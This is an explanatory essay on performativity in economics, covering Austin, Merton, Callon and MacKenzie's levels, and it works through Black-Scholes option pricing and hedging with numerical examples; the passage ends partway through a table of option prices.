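# Performativity: how models change the systems they describe, from option pricing to AI scaling laws and benchmarks

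## How a description can change what it describes

A model is performative when its use affects the world. In the stronger senses of the term, its use affects what the model describes. The idea began in the philosophy of language. Sociologists later applied it to economics, where the best-known case is the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options (contracts that give the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date). The same question arises about artificial intelligence (AI). A formula that predicts how well a larger AI system will perform may persuade a company to build one, and a test that compares AI systems may give their developers a target.

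A theory about prices can change those prices, because the people who set them can read the theory and act on it. A theory of planetary orbits has no such effect on the orbits, even if every astronomer believes it. Suppose an economist publishes a theory that values a certain contract at $5 when it trades for $4. Traders who believe the theory buy the contract, and their buying pushes the price up towards $5. The theory then matches the market better than before, partly because traders acted on it. A theory can also make itself less accurate. If it predicts that prices will jump every January, traders buy in December, and the January jump shrinks or disappears.

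### Models and their target systems

The models discussed here are simplified representations. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the models of finance theory as verbal and mathematical accounts of markets, which economists deliberately simplify so that they can reason precisely. Typical simplifications are that traders pay no commissions and that everyone can borrow and lend at the same interest rate. Economists know these assumptions are false, and their standard defence comes from a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman, which argued that theories should be judged by their predictions and called economic theory an engine for analysing the world, not a photograph of it. MacKenzie uses "engine" in a different sense, to mean that finance theory altered the markets it analysed.

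A model's target system is the part of the world it is meant to describe, such as a particular options market or the AI models of a given period. The target needs to be specified because using a model nearly always changes something. In *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, the philosopher Jakob Ortmann gives the example of a doctor who advises a patient about exercise. The patient may well change her habits, but the doctor's claim was about the link between exercise and health, which the consultation doesn't change.

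Publishing an epidemic model's projections could change a quantity in the model itself. The projections depend on how far people comply with restrictions, and compliance depends partly on how dangerous the published projections make the disease look. Ortmann finds this effect plausible but notes that the philosophers who proposed it offered little evidence that it had happened.

In everyday English, "performative" often means insincere, or done for show. That is not the meaning used here. Academics also use the word loosely. Caliskan and three colleagues reviewed 3,532 works with "performativity" in their titles. Caliskan reports in *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* that they found the word had come to mean many things, and that some writers treated everything as performative.

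### Saying and doing

The term goes back to *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), a set of lectures the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave at Harvard in 1955. Austin pointed out that some sentences look like statements but don't describe anything, whereas philosophers had long assumed that statements only describe some state of affairs, truly or falsely. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not reporting one. The same goes for naming a ship at its launch, or leaving a watch to a brother in a will. Austin called these performative utterances and contrasted them with "constatives", which report facts. A performative utterance is neither true nor false, but it can go wrong in other ways. The other person may not take the bet, or the person who smashes the bottle against the ship may have no authority to name it.

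Later in the same lectures he took the distinction apart. Stating something, he argued, is as much an act as betting or warning, and it can misfire for similar reasons. A speaker who has no means of knowing how many people are in the next room is in no position to *state* that there are fifty; he can only guess. Acts, for their part, have to answer to facts. A warning that a bull is about to charge is open to the objection that the bull is doing nothing of the kind. Even plain descriptions do not all sort into true and false. Austin's example is "France is hexagonal", which may do for a general but not for a geographer. (Much the same holds for models, whose fit comes in degrees and depends on what the user wants from them.)

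So he stopped dividing sentences into two kinds and instead distinguished three kinds of act, all of which a speaker can perform with a single sentence. For example, a man might say "Shoot her!"

- The locutionary act is uttering the words with their meaning, where "shoot" means shoot and "her" refers to a particular woman.
- The illocutionary act is what he does *in* saying them. He orders or urges someone to shoot.
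- The perlocutionary act is what he brings about *by* saying them. He persuades the other person to shoot.

Convention determines whether a speaker has given an order, but whether the speaker has persuaded anyone depends on what the hearer then thinks and does. This is why people can warn someone by saying "I warn you that" but cannot convince someone by saying "I convince you that".

The philosopher Uskali Mäki complained in 2013 that sociologists of finance had misread Austin. He argued that saying "I bet you" in the right circumstances *is* betting, whereas publishing a theory is never itself a market practice and at most causes traders to behave differently. Ortmann accepts that the link is causal but replies that Austin's scheme already covers causal effects, as perlocution. That seems right as a reading of Austin. Mäki's point still matters for evidence, because witnesses can confirm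 that a bet took place, but a researcher who claims that a theory moved prices has to establish cause and effect and rule out other causes.

### Beliefs that come true

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, had already described one way in which the causation can work. His example is an invented bank, the Last National, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its debts. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks such a bank run into steps, roughly as follows:

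1. One depositor comes to believe that the bank is insolvent and withdraws her money.
2. Other depositors notice, take the withdrawal as a sign of trouble, and withdraw theirs.
3. Each withdrawal leaves the bank with less cash, and gives the remaining depositors more reason to think the rumour true.
4. The bank fails, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once.

The depositors need not be foolish. As Biggs observes, they lose little by withdrawing savings from a sound bank but may lose everything by leaving them in an unsound one, and waiting for better information adds to the danger. The mistake comes afterwards, when people take the collapse as proof that the rumour was right all along. Biggs makes this misunderstanding part of the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If the bank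 was insolvent before the rumour started, the answer is no, and the depositors had noticed an existing fact.

Merton was more concerned with racial discrimination than with banks. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of many other jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike, and so confirmed the charge. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. This before-and-after comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since other things changed in those industries over the same decades.

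Bank runs are weaker evidence for self-fulfilling beliefs than their fame as an example suggests. Biggs reviews work by economic historians on American banks before federal deposit insurance. In the panic of 1893, the banks that stopped paying out and later reopened looked no different from banks that had no trouble, so runs probably did hit sound institutions. In the 1920s, deposit insurance in some states seems to have halved the number of suspensions caused by runs, but runs caused only a small share of all suspensions. In the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set his story, the banks that failed had been in worse shape beforehand than the ones that survived. Solvent banks tended to keep the confidence of their large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances. The belief that a bank will fail can make it fail, but there is little sign that this often destroyed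 healthy banks.

Merton also mentioned the reverse case in a footnote. A "suicidal prophecy" changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail, as with the traders who buy in December.

### Loops with no mistake in them

Merton's examples start with a false belief. The sociologist Barry Barnes, in his 1983 article "Social Life as Bootstrapped Induction", described the same kind of loop in cases where nobody is wrong. People learn by observing how others treat a thing, which is the "induction" of the title, and act accordingly. Others then learn from their behaviour. The induction is "bootstrapped" because the belief produces the behaviour that supports it.

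Money is the standard illustration. Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, follows Barnes in arguing that a metal disc is a coin because people regard it and treat it as one. A shopkeeper takes the disc because she expects her supplier to take it, and the supplier has the same reason. Each person's belief is about what other people think and do, but the system as a whole is about nothing beyond itself. It still has material consequences, because people who have nothing that others will accept as money cannot buy food. MacKenzie mentions other cases from Barnes, such as the leader who is a leader because followers regard him as one, and names the strongest of his own levels of performativity "Barnesian" after Barnes.

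Bloor thinks Merton missed how general his own idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy was. If a rumour can ruin a bank, then a sound bank's soundness must also depend partly on belief, since depositors leave their money in it partly because they expect others to do so. Biggs prefers to use the term more narrowly. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do, but they know that this is the reason, so no prophecy has misled them. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it matters for models because traders who use a pricing formula may know that other traders use it too. MacKenzie avoids the word "prophecy" partly because it suggests a false or arbitrary belief, and denies that just any option formula could have made itself true.

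An experiment that Biggs describes gives some idea of the limits to what belief can do. Salganik and Watts put songs by real groups on a website and showed visitors how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. Partway through, they inverted the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Downloads shifted sharply towards the songs with the falsely high counts, but over time the very best songs climbed back up. A coin's value depends almost entirely on what people believe about it, while a song's popularity also depends on how it sounds. Most things that economists model are more like songs, in that beliefs only partly determine them.

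### Economics as part of the economy

The French sociologist Michel Callon made a much broader claim in 1998, writing that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He used "economics" to mean every activity aimed at understanding, analysing or equipping markets, inside or outside universities.

"Formats" is the least obvious of the three verbs. Callon argues that people can calculate and trade only after someone has settled what the calculation includes and what it leaves out. MacKenzie illustrates this with the Chicago grain trade, drawing on the historian William Cronon. Farmers once shipped their grain in sacks, and each sack remained the grower's property until it reached the final buyer. In the nineteenth century, railroad cars and steam-powered elevators replaced the sacks. The elevators mixed everyone's grain in large bins, and each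 owner got a paper receipt for an equal quantity of similar grain. Inspectors sorted the grain into grades. "No. 1 white winter wheat" had to be plump and well cleaned, while "No. 2" was sound but not as clean. Traders could then buy and sell 5,000 bushels of No. 2 wheat before it was harvested.

A grade is a description of wheat, and this trade could not have existed without it. The market also needed the elevators, honest scales, and inspectors who were hard to bribe.

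MacKenzie has another reason not to speak of prophecies. The depositors in a bank run have to believe the rumour, or at least fear that others do, but a model built into software or an office routine can affect what happens even if the people using it doubt it or have never heard of it.

Callon's thesis is easy to overstate, and he sometimes overstated it himself. Ortmann points out that Callon, in a 2007 essay, calls a discourse performative if it helps to construct the reality it describes, and two pages later says that *all* science is performative. Both claims cannot be true, because astronomers' theories do not help to construct the stars they describe. The broad definition of economics is also a problem. If everyone who equips a market is doing economics, then economics shapes markets more or less by definition, and no evidence could count against the thesis. The thesis becomes testable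 when it concerns a particular model and a particular target system.

For any such pair, a researcher has to ask who uses the model, and whether they do so knowingly or through a tool that has the model built into it. The researcher also has to ask what, if anything, would have gone differently without the model, and whether those differences lie in the target system or somewhere else, as with the doctor's patient. The last question is whether the change brings the target system closer to the model's description or takes it further away. This is the hardest to answer because it requires measuring how well the description fits the system both before and after people adopt the model, and even a clear improvement may have another cause.

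## Generic, effective and Barnesian performativity

MacKenzie builds these questions into a classification with three levels, plus an opposite for the strongest one. His definitions cover any "aspect of economics", which can be a theory, a concept, a procedure or a data set as well as a model. For models, they come to this:

- Generic performativity: people who take part in an economic process, or who regulate it, use the model.
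- Effective performativity: their use of the model has an effect on the process.
- Barnesian performativity: their use of the model makes the process more like the model's description of it.
- Counterperformativity: their use of the model makes the process less like the model's description of it.

Any case of Barnesian performativity or counterperformativity is also a case of effective performativity, and any effective case is also generic. MacKenzie draws the levels as nested areas and warns that their sizes are arbitrary, because he has not tried to estimate how common each level is.

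### One formula at every level

Suppose an economist publishes a formula that values any house in a certain town at 200 times its monthly rent. A house that would rent for $1,000 a month is valued at $200,000. The target system is the sale prices of houses in that town. Before anyone uses the formula, sale prices differ from the formula's values by 15% on average.

Some estate agents begin to quote the formula to their clients. This is generic performativity, and a researcher can establish it by observation. MacKenzie cautions that the surviving records may be too sparse to settle the matter, and that the researcher has to look beyond what people say and write, because procedures and equipment can have economics built into them. The town's bank, for example, might put the formula into the software that approves mortgages, and its loan officers might never mention it.

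Effective performativity is harder to establish, because the agents may quote the formula but still price houses exactly as they did before. MacKenzie calls such use "epiphenomenal", a gloss on a process that would have turned out much the same without it. He cites the American radio spectrum auctions as a possible real case. They were celebrated as a triumph of game theory, but Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah have in effect suggested that the theory made little difference.

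Ideally, a researcher would compare the same town with and without the formula. Since she can't, she finds a similar town where nobody uses it. Say houses take ten weeks to sell there and six weeks in the first town. Perhaps the formula reduced haggling, but the towns probably differ in other ways too. MacKenzie accepts that such comparisons often involve some conjecture.

Faster sales would make the formula effective without making it any more accurate. The "Chicago Boys" are a real example of why effect and accuracy need to be judged separately. They were Chilean economists whom Milton Friedman and his University of Chicago colleagues trained between 1955 and 1964. Under General Pinochet, they set about rebuilding Chile's economy around free markets. Few people would deny that their economics made a difference to Chile, but this doesn't show that the Chilean economy then behaved as their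 models described.

Suppose the average gap between sale prices and the formula has fallen from 15% to 5% after three years. Agents advise sellers to ask for the formula price, and the bank refuses to lend more than that, so higher offers fall through. If these practices narrowed the gap, the formula's performativity is Barnesian. The smaller gap is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, since a new website listing rents and sale prices might have had the same effect. It would help to know whether the gap also narrowed in the other town, and whether it narrowed first among houses bought with the bank's loans.

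The gap is hard to measure. Many owners live in their houses, so there is no rent to observe and somebody has to estimate it. If agents do this by dividing sale prices by 200, the formula will fit perfectly, but the fit will be no evidence that the formula is accurate. MacKenzie describes a similar problem in finance. The Black-Scholes formula requires a figure for how variable the share price is, which nobody can observe directly, so there is no single theoretical price to compare with the market price. Tests of other finance models usually depended on further assumptions about markets, so economists could blame those assumptions when a test failed.

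Counterperformativity can arise from the same formula. Suppose owners learn that the bank values houses by their rent. Before selling, an owner finds a tenant who will sign a lease for $1,200 a month, and secretly waives two months' rent each year. The tenant pays an average of $1,000 a month, but the formula gives a value of $240,000 based on the lease. Buyers who know about the trick still offer $200,000. As more owners do this, the use of the formula makes it fit sale prices less well.

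A model can fail without being counterperformative. If the town's main employer closes and house prices fall faster than rents, the formula will be wrong, but not because people used it. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford state explicitly that the use of the model has to undermine the model's own postulates. Evidence that a model stopped fitting is therefore not enough to show counterperformativity, just as evidence that it began to fit is not enough to show Barnesian performativity.

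### Why MacKenzie avoids "self-fulfilling prophecy"

Barnesian performativity looks very like Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, and counterperformativity like a prophecy that defeats itself. MacKenzie has three reasons for using other words, two of them mentioned earlier:

1. He wants the terms to show that the strong cases belong to something broader, the incorporation of economics into the infrastructure of markets. "Prophecy" has no weaker levels.
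2. Models can work through software and routines as well as through beliefs. A house buyer who thinks the rent formula is nonsense still cannot borrow more than the bank's program allows.
3. "Prophecy" suggests a false or arbitrary belief.

Index funds, which hold the shares that make up a market index, illustrate the point about routines. The Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory of how share prices reflect risk, implies that all investors hold the same mix of risky assets. That was plainly untrue, and it troubled the model's developer, William Sharpe. Index funds grew out of academic finance, and MacKenzie observes that their popularity has made the prediction "less untrue". Savers whose pensions are in index funds contribute to this even if they have never heard of the model.

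The contrast between performativity and self-fulfilling prophecy can be exaggerated. Callon wrote that a prophecy succeeds or fails through beliefs alone, while performativity also involves equipment and other material things. The philosopher Francesco Guala disagrees in *Performativity Rationalized* (2015), pointing out that prophecies also need favourable conditions. Someone who says "I'll meet you here at noon" is relying on more than the other person's belief, because a flat tyre can spoil the meeting. MacKenzie's own point still holds, because it concerns people who are affected by a model they don't believe in.

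His worry about false beliefs is mainly about connotation. In a 2006 essay on MacKenzie's book, the sociologist Kieran Healy recalls that Daya Krishna argued in 1971 that a belief need not be false to be self-fulfilling. Anyone who accepts this can call the Black-Scholes formula a self-fulfilling prophecy without implying that it is false.

### A formula that was half or double

MacKenzie uses a thought experiment to argue that not just any option formula could have become true through use. He supposes that Black and Scholes had made an algebra error and published a formula giving half or double the option prices of the real one, that nobody noticed, and that traders widely adopted it. He argues that this could not have lasted, because buyers or sellers would have kept losing money and other traders could have profited from the error through arbitrage, which is trading that exploits price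 discrepancies at little or no risk.

Guala borrows a simplified case from MacKenzie in which the profit can be calculated. A share costs $100 today and will be worth either $50 or $200 in a year. An option gives its holder the right to buy the share in a year for $150. Money earns 5% interest.

Someone who buys one share and sells three of these options will have $50 in a year whether the share rises or falls. If it falls to $50, nobody uses the options and she has a share worth $50. If it rises to $200, she loses $50 on each option, or $150 in total, which leaves her with $50. A guaranteed $50 in a year is worth $47.62 today. Since the share costs $100, the three options have to sell for the remaining $52.38 in total, or $17.46 each.

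Suppose the faulty formula doubles this to $34.92. A trader sells three options for $104.76, buys a share for $100 and keeps the remaining $4.76. She has put up no money of her own, and in a year she will have another $50 whatever happens.

If the formula halves the price to $8.73, she does the reverse. She borrows a share, sells it for $100, buys three options for $26.19 and deposits the remaining $73.81, which grows to $77.50. Buying back the share costs her $50, net of any gain on the options, so she makes a certain profit of $27.50.

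Other traders would copy her. They sell options when the price is above $17.46 and buy them when it is below, which pushes the price towards $17.46. Traders who keep using the faulty formula lose money until they give it up.

Healy thinks MacKenzie should take his own argument further. If a wrong formula would have failed, then the real one succeeded partly because it was a discovery about how to price options under the rules of those markets. Yet when MacKenzie explains the formula's success later in the book, he emphasizes its other merits, such as its grounding in theory and its public availability.

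Healy still allows that performativity explains something. The formula's fit with prices later got worse, which would be odd if it were the correct way to price options for all time. He compares the formula to a trick in an example from Wittgenstein, where someone shows the players of a game a simple way for whoever starts to always win. The trick already existed before anyone noticed it, but the players cannot go on playing as before once they know it.

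Guala points out that a Black-Scholes price is safe from arbitrage only if the model's assumptions hold, including the assumption that markets are perfectly efficient. In the example above, trading is free. If it cost $1 to trade each option, nobody could profit from a formula that was wrong by 50 cents. Arbitrage therefore rules out big errors, such as a factor of two, but allows some small ones, and within that range traders' shared habits could decide the price.

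How much room a model has to be wrong depends on the system it describes. Nobody can borrow a house to sell it, so if the rent formula put houses 20% too high, sceptics would have no easy way to profit from the mistake, and it might last for years. MacKenzie's argument is strong for heavily traded options but much weaker where people cannot bet against a model.

### Causing a change and making a promise

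Some philosophers object to the word "performativity" itself. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, leaves aside whether models have changed markets. He objects that a theory can at most cause changes, whereas saying "I promise to pay you" constitutes a promise. He finds no such constitution at any of MacKenzie's three levels, because people have to learn a model, argue about it and use it before it changes a market, and each of those steps is causal.

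He also notes that Barnesian performativity is a matter of degree, unlike promising. It only requires that a model become *more* accurate, whereas if Ann promises to pay Bob 100 euros tomorrow, she has made a complete promise to pay exactly that amount.

Mäki then asks why, on MacKenzie's definitions, physics does not "perform" bridges, since engineers use it and it affects what they build. The comparison is a problem for the generic and effective levels, which do seem to cover engineering once the word "economic" is removed. It is less of a problem for the Barnesian level, because building a bridge with the laws of mechanics doesn't make those laws more accurate, whereas MacKenzie claims that using the option formula improved its fit.

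Mäki wants to keep the two relations distinct. Markets contain many performatives in Austin's sense, such as contracts and bids, and these are links in the longer causal chain from a theory to prices. He thinks that calling the whole chain performative makes these acts hard to distinguish from the rest of it.

Guala defends MacKenzie's usage by arguing that promises and pricing formulas both serve to coordinate people. He imagines two tribes grazing cattle in one valley. If both use the same patch of grass, they will fight, and if neither does, the grass goes to waste. A shaman whom both tribes respect declares that the northern land belongs to one tribe and the southern land to the other. His words create a border because each tribe now expects the other to keep to its side, although they seem to work by magic.

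Prices pose a similar problem. If Ann would pay up to $100 for a book and Bob would take anything over $80, they need some way to settle on a price in between. According to Guala, the Black-Scholes formula gave options traders a way to do this because it had the authority of science, traders could understand its few inputs, and it was public, so each trader could expect others to use it too.

Guala also argues that "constitution" is probably an illusion of grammar. "Promise" is shorthand for a set of consequences: if Ann does not pay, Bob may reproach her or demand compensation, and other people will back him. If we replace the word with those consequences, it sounds odd to say that Ann's words *constitute* an expectation that people will think badly of her if she keeps the money, but natural to say that they *bring about* that expectation. Bringing something about is causal, so on this view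 promises and formulas differ less than Mäki thinks.

Guala admits that other philosophers reject this analysis. One objection is that a known cheat who says "I promise" to pay has still promised, even if nobody expects him to pay. Guala could reply that people still expect to be entitled to complain if he doesn't.

Mickey Peled, a researcher in the history and philosophy of science, answered Mäki in 2020 by defending the idea of constitution. Like Mäki, Peled assumes a sharp line between Austin's kinds of act, but he takes his idea of constitution from the philosopher Brian Epstein's work on social groups. Players make up a football squad, for example, but they do not cause it in the way that rain causes a flood. Peled proposes that facts in a model can stand in this relation to facts about an economic phenomenon. He adds that the facts need not match one to one, so an assumption in the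 model does not have to be what makes the corresponding fact true of the market.

If Peled is right, economists may help constitute parts of a market as well as influence it. Showing that prices moved towards a formula would still require the same before-and-after evidence, whichever theory of constitution is correct. Mäki and Guala disagree about what a promise is, but they agree that theories affect prices by causing people to act differently.

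### What counts as an effect, and on what

Ortmann's more practical complaint is that "effective" does not pick out a clear level. The town's estate agents are part of its housing market, so the market has already changed when they start quoting the formula. It seems to follow that whenever participants use a model, the use is effective, and the generic and effective levels are the same.

MacKenzie does require that the process differ in some *significant* way, but as Ortmann says, he gives no guidance on where to draw the line. Researchers can make the distinction testable by naming an outcome in advance; without one, "effective" means very little. For example, the agents' use of the formula might affect how long houses take to sell but not their prices, and a researcher can check both. Healy remarks that MacKenzie rarely uses the generic and effective labels after his opening chapter.

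Caliskan and his colleagues sort cases more specifically, by whether a representation alters devices, actors, other representations or networks. This helps describe an effect, but it doesn't show whether the model fits better or worse afterwards.

Ortmann uses "generic" more broadly than MacKenzie does. Spreading a claim or model is generically performative if it has any effect on the world. It is *reflexively* performative if it affects the target system in a way that bears on the claim's accuracy. In the most extreme case, "constitutive" performativity, the words create the thing they refer to, as in "I resign". These definitions depend on the effects of spreading a claim and don't mention participants in economic processes, so they apply to any science. MacKenzie's definitions are hard to extend to astronomy, because the objects astronomers study cannot know about their work.

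Reflexive performativity covers both Barnesian performativity, in which using a model makes it more accurate, and counterperformativity, in which using it makes it less accurate. The broader term is useful when the direction of the change is unknown, but MacKenzie's two terms are still needed to specify the direction.

Applying the scheme also requires saying what a model is about. Ortmann's main example is the Black-Scholes formula. It can be read as a description of market prices, in which case traders who adopt it may change how accurate it is. It can also be read as a conditional statement that if the share price varies this much and certain other assumptions hold, then this is the rational price for the option. Nothing traders do can make that conditional true or false, so on this reading the formula was at most generically performative, however much it changed the markets. Ortmann finds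 both readings in Black and Scholes's 1973 paper, which in some places offers traders a guide to profit and in others checks the formula against actual prices.

Whether a case is Barnesian performativity or counterperformativity can also depend on which claim is considered. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, share prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can beat the market by studying past prices. Researchers testing it found exceptions, or "anomalies", and MacKenzie reports that investors who tried to profit from them often seem to have shrunk or removed them. Their trades made the hypothesis more accurate, which is Barnesian performativity if the investors were acting on the hypothesis. The trades also made the claim that there was an anomaly less accurate, which is counterperformativity.

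Once a researcher has named a model and its target system, whether the model is performative is a question of fact. The test is whether using the model changed how well it fits that system. Two researchers who name different targets can both be right even if they reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### Influence as an aim of modelling

If models can change what people do, modellers might reasonably try to change it for the better. Philosophers have debated this in connection with Covid-19. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published its "Report 9". White recounts in *How models change the world* that the report predicted the epidemic would overwhelm Britain's National Health Service within weeks unless the government took drastic action, and that within days the government reversed its policy and announced restrictions.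 White calls the report pivotal. The timing supports that, but showing effective performativity also requires some idea of what ministers would have done without the report, for instance in response to news from countries where the epidemic was further advanced.

White and three other philosophers had examined the case in more detail in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021). They argued that the Imperial model may have had an influence through scientific advice, policy and individuals' own responses. Such influence can make a model's predictions inaccurate, they argued, but it also gives the model another way to succeed, by changing the course of the epidemic. They compared epidemiologists to doctors. Nobody thinks a doctor is unqualified because she cannot say exactly how much longer a patient would live if he exercised,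 and in their view it is equally unhelpful to judge epidemic models on prediction alone.

Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied in 2022 that influencing behaviour is never a justified purpose for a model, and called the opposite view a "serious threat to democratic decision making". Ortmann explains the worry by returning to the example of the doctor. The doctor's advice is good because exercise does prolong life. If changing the patient's behaviour were a separate goal alongside telling the truth, it could justify exaggerating the danger to frighten him into exercising, which hardly anyone would accept from a doctor.

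The two sides disagree less than they seem to when the model's output is a conditional warning. Report 9 predicted disaster *unless* the government acted. The government acted, which left the warning untested but did not make it false. A modeller can publish such a warning in the hope of influencing policy and still be judged entirely on whether it is true. The two sides conflict when an exaggerated figure would save more lives than an honest one. Winsberg and Harvard have the better case here, because counting influence as a success in its own right rewards the exaggeration and leaves voters and ministers making decisions based on figures that someone chose for their effect.

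Their position is harder to apply when publishing a projection affects whether it comes true. Suppose people comply with restrictions when they expect their neighbours to. If modellers project 80% compliance, 80% of people comply, and if they project 50%, 50% do. Either projection would be accurate once published, so a duty to be accurate gives the modellers no reason to choose one over the other, but a wish to save lives gives them a reason to publish the higher one.

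## How the Black-Scholes model entered the options market

MacKenzie's main case of Barnesian performativity is the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973 as the first modern options market. That year Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their option-pricing formula, and Robert C. Merton published a more rigorous treatment of the theory. Merton is the son of Robert K. Merton, who described the self-fulfilling prophecy. In *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003), MacKenzie acknowledges that he chose option theory partly because it looked like a promising place to find performativity. The case can therefore show that a model is able to change a market, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

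### Pricing an option by copying it

A call is an option to buy, a put is an option to sell, and the strike price is the price set in the contract. Suppose someone holds a call on a share with a strike price of $100. If the share is worth $130 when the option expires, she buys it for $100 and gains $30, minus what she paid for the option. If the share is worth $90, she lets the option lapse and loses only what she paid for it. Working out what she should pay for the option is difficult.

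One way to price an option is to estimate how likely each final share price is and average the payoffs using those probabilities. Case Sprenkle, a graduate student at Yale, tried this around 1960 for warrants, which are call options that a company issues on its own shares. His formula depended on how fast investors expected the share to rise and how they felt about risk, and he could not work out either from market prices. Paul Samuelson and other economists had similar problems in the 1960s.

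Meanwhile, the mathematician Edward Thorp and the economist Sheen Kassouf were making money from warrants. They sold warrants that looked overpriced and hedged by buying some of the company's shares to offset the risk. If the share price rose, they lost on the warrants but gained about as much on the shares. The number of shares they needed depended on how much the warrant's price moved for each dollar change in the share price.

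Thorp and Kassouf were using their hedge to earn far more than the interest rate at low risk. Black and Scholes arrived at the same hedge but assumed that, in a properly working market, a hedged position could earn only the interest rate. That assumption was enough to determine the option's price.

The earlier example shows how. A share costs $100 and will be worth either $50 or $200 in a year, interest is 5%, and the option is the right to buy the share for $150. Instead of buying the option, a trader could buy a third of a share for $33.33, borrowing $15.87 of the money. In a year she owes $16.67. If the share has fallen to $50, her third is worth $16.67, which repays the loan and leaves nothing. If it has risen to $200, her third is worth $66.67, which leaves her $50 after she repays the loan. Either way, she ends up with the same amount the option would have paid.

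The share and the loan form a replicating portfolio. It costs the trader $17.46 of her own money, so the option should also cost $17.46, since any other price would allow arbitrage. This no-arbitrage argument does not depend on how likely the share is to rise. An optimist and a pessimist should agree on $17.46, as long as they agree that $50 and $200 are the two possible outcomes.

Real share prices can end at any value, so no fixed portfolio will match an option. Merton solved this by imagining a trader who continuously adjusts the portfolio so that it matches the option through every small movement in the share price. Black and Scholes had originally relied on the Capital Asset Pricing Model. They accepted that their hedge left some risk, but argued that investors could diversify it away and so would not demand extra return for bearing it. Their 1973 paper included both arguments. Black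 continued to prefer the original one, because even tiny trading costs make continuous adjustment impossible.

### The formula and a worked example

For a call option on a share that pays no dividends, the formula is:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

- C is the price of the option today.
- S is the price of the share today.
- K is the strike price.
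- T is the time until the option expires, in years.
- r is the riskless interest rate, compounded continuously.
- σ (sigma) is the share's volatility, which is the standard deviation of its returns over a year. At a volatility of 20%, the return in about two years out of three falls within 20 percentage points of its average.
- ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Multiplying by e^(−rT) converts a sum due at expiry into its value today.
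- N(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below x.

The formula describes a replicating portfolio of shares and a loan. The first term is the value of the shares, and the second is the size of the loan. N(d₁) is the hedge ratio, the number of shares to hold for each option.

In this example, a share trades at $100, and an option on it has a strike price of $100 and one year to run. The interest rate is 5% and volatility is 20%.

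1. Since S and K are equal, ln(S/K) is zero. So d₁ is (0.05 + 0.02) / 0.20 = 0.35, and d₂ is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.
2. Tables of the bell curve give N(0.35) = 0.637 and N(0.15) = 0.560.
3. The portfolio holds 0.637 of a share, worth about $63.68.
4. The loan is $100 × 0.951 × 0.560, or about $53.23.
5. The option is worth $63.68 − $53.23 = $10.45.

Suppose a trader sells options on 1,000 shares at this price and buys 637 shares as a hedge. If the share price rises to $101, each option is worth about $11.10 and the hedge ratio rises to 0.655. She has lost about $646 on the options and made $637 on the shares, a net loss of about $9. She then buys another 18 shares to update the hedge. If the share price had fallen by $1, she would also have lost about $9, but would then have sold some shares.

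The passing of time makes up for these small losses, because the option she sold loses value as it nears expiry. A share with 20% volatility typically moves by about $1.26 in a day. A move that size in either direction costs her about $15, and she gains about $15 after interest from the passing of a day. The two balance when the option is priced at $10.45. She loses money overall if the share turns out to be more volatile than 20%, and makes money if it turns out to be less volatile. Traders who hedge their options therefore mainly have to judge volatility.

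### Implied volatility

The interest rate, the share price and the terms of the option are easy to look up. Only the share's future volatility is uncertain. But if traders know an option's market price, they can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would produce that price, called the implied volatility. Suppose the option in the example sells for $12.34. The formula gives $10.45 at 20% volatility, $12.34 at 25% and $14.23 at 30%, so the implied volatility is 25%.

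Implied volatility can also be used to test the model. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on a share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. If one option's price implies a volatility of 25% and another's implies 20%, at least one of those prices must differ from the model's. MacKenzie calls this the model's key econometric test.

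The test only compares options with each other, so it doesn't require knowing the share's future volatility, which nobody can observe. But this means the model can pass while market prices are badly wrong. If every option on a share implied a volatility of 35%, the model would pass, even if the share's volatility over the following year turned out to be 20% and everyone who bought options had overpaid.

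### From printed sheets to prices

The Chicago Board of Trade, which dealt mainly in grain, set up the options exchange as an offshoot. Founding it took a lot of unpaid work. MacKenzie compares this work to donating blood, since traders would benefit from the exchange whether or not they had helped. A purely selfish trader would have left the work to others. Standard economic models assume people are selfish in this way, so if the founders had acted as those models assume, the market that the option model described might never have existed.

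MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that option theory succeeded because traders used it in arbitrage and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, rather than because it discovered existing price patterns.

The arbitrage began with a practical problem. Anyone with a set of tables could work out a Black-Scholes price by hand, but not in the middle of trading, with the share price moving. Black therefore sold printed sheets of theoretical option prices, which traders could consult during the day. Part of such a sheet, calculated here for a share with 20% volatility, options with a year to run and interest at 5%, would look like this:

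| Share price | Strike $100: value | Strike $100: hedge ratio | Strike $110: value | Strike $110: hedge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | $7.51 | 0.54 | $4.04 | 0.35 |
| $100 | $10.45 | 0.64 | $6.04 | 0.45 |
| $105 | $13.86 | 0.72 | $8.53 | 0.55 |

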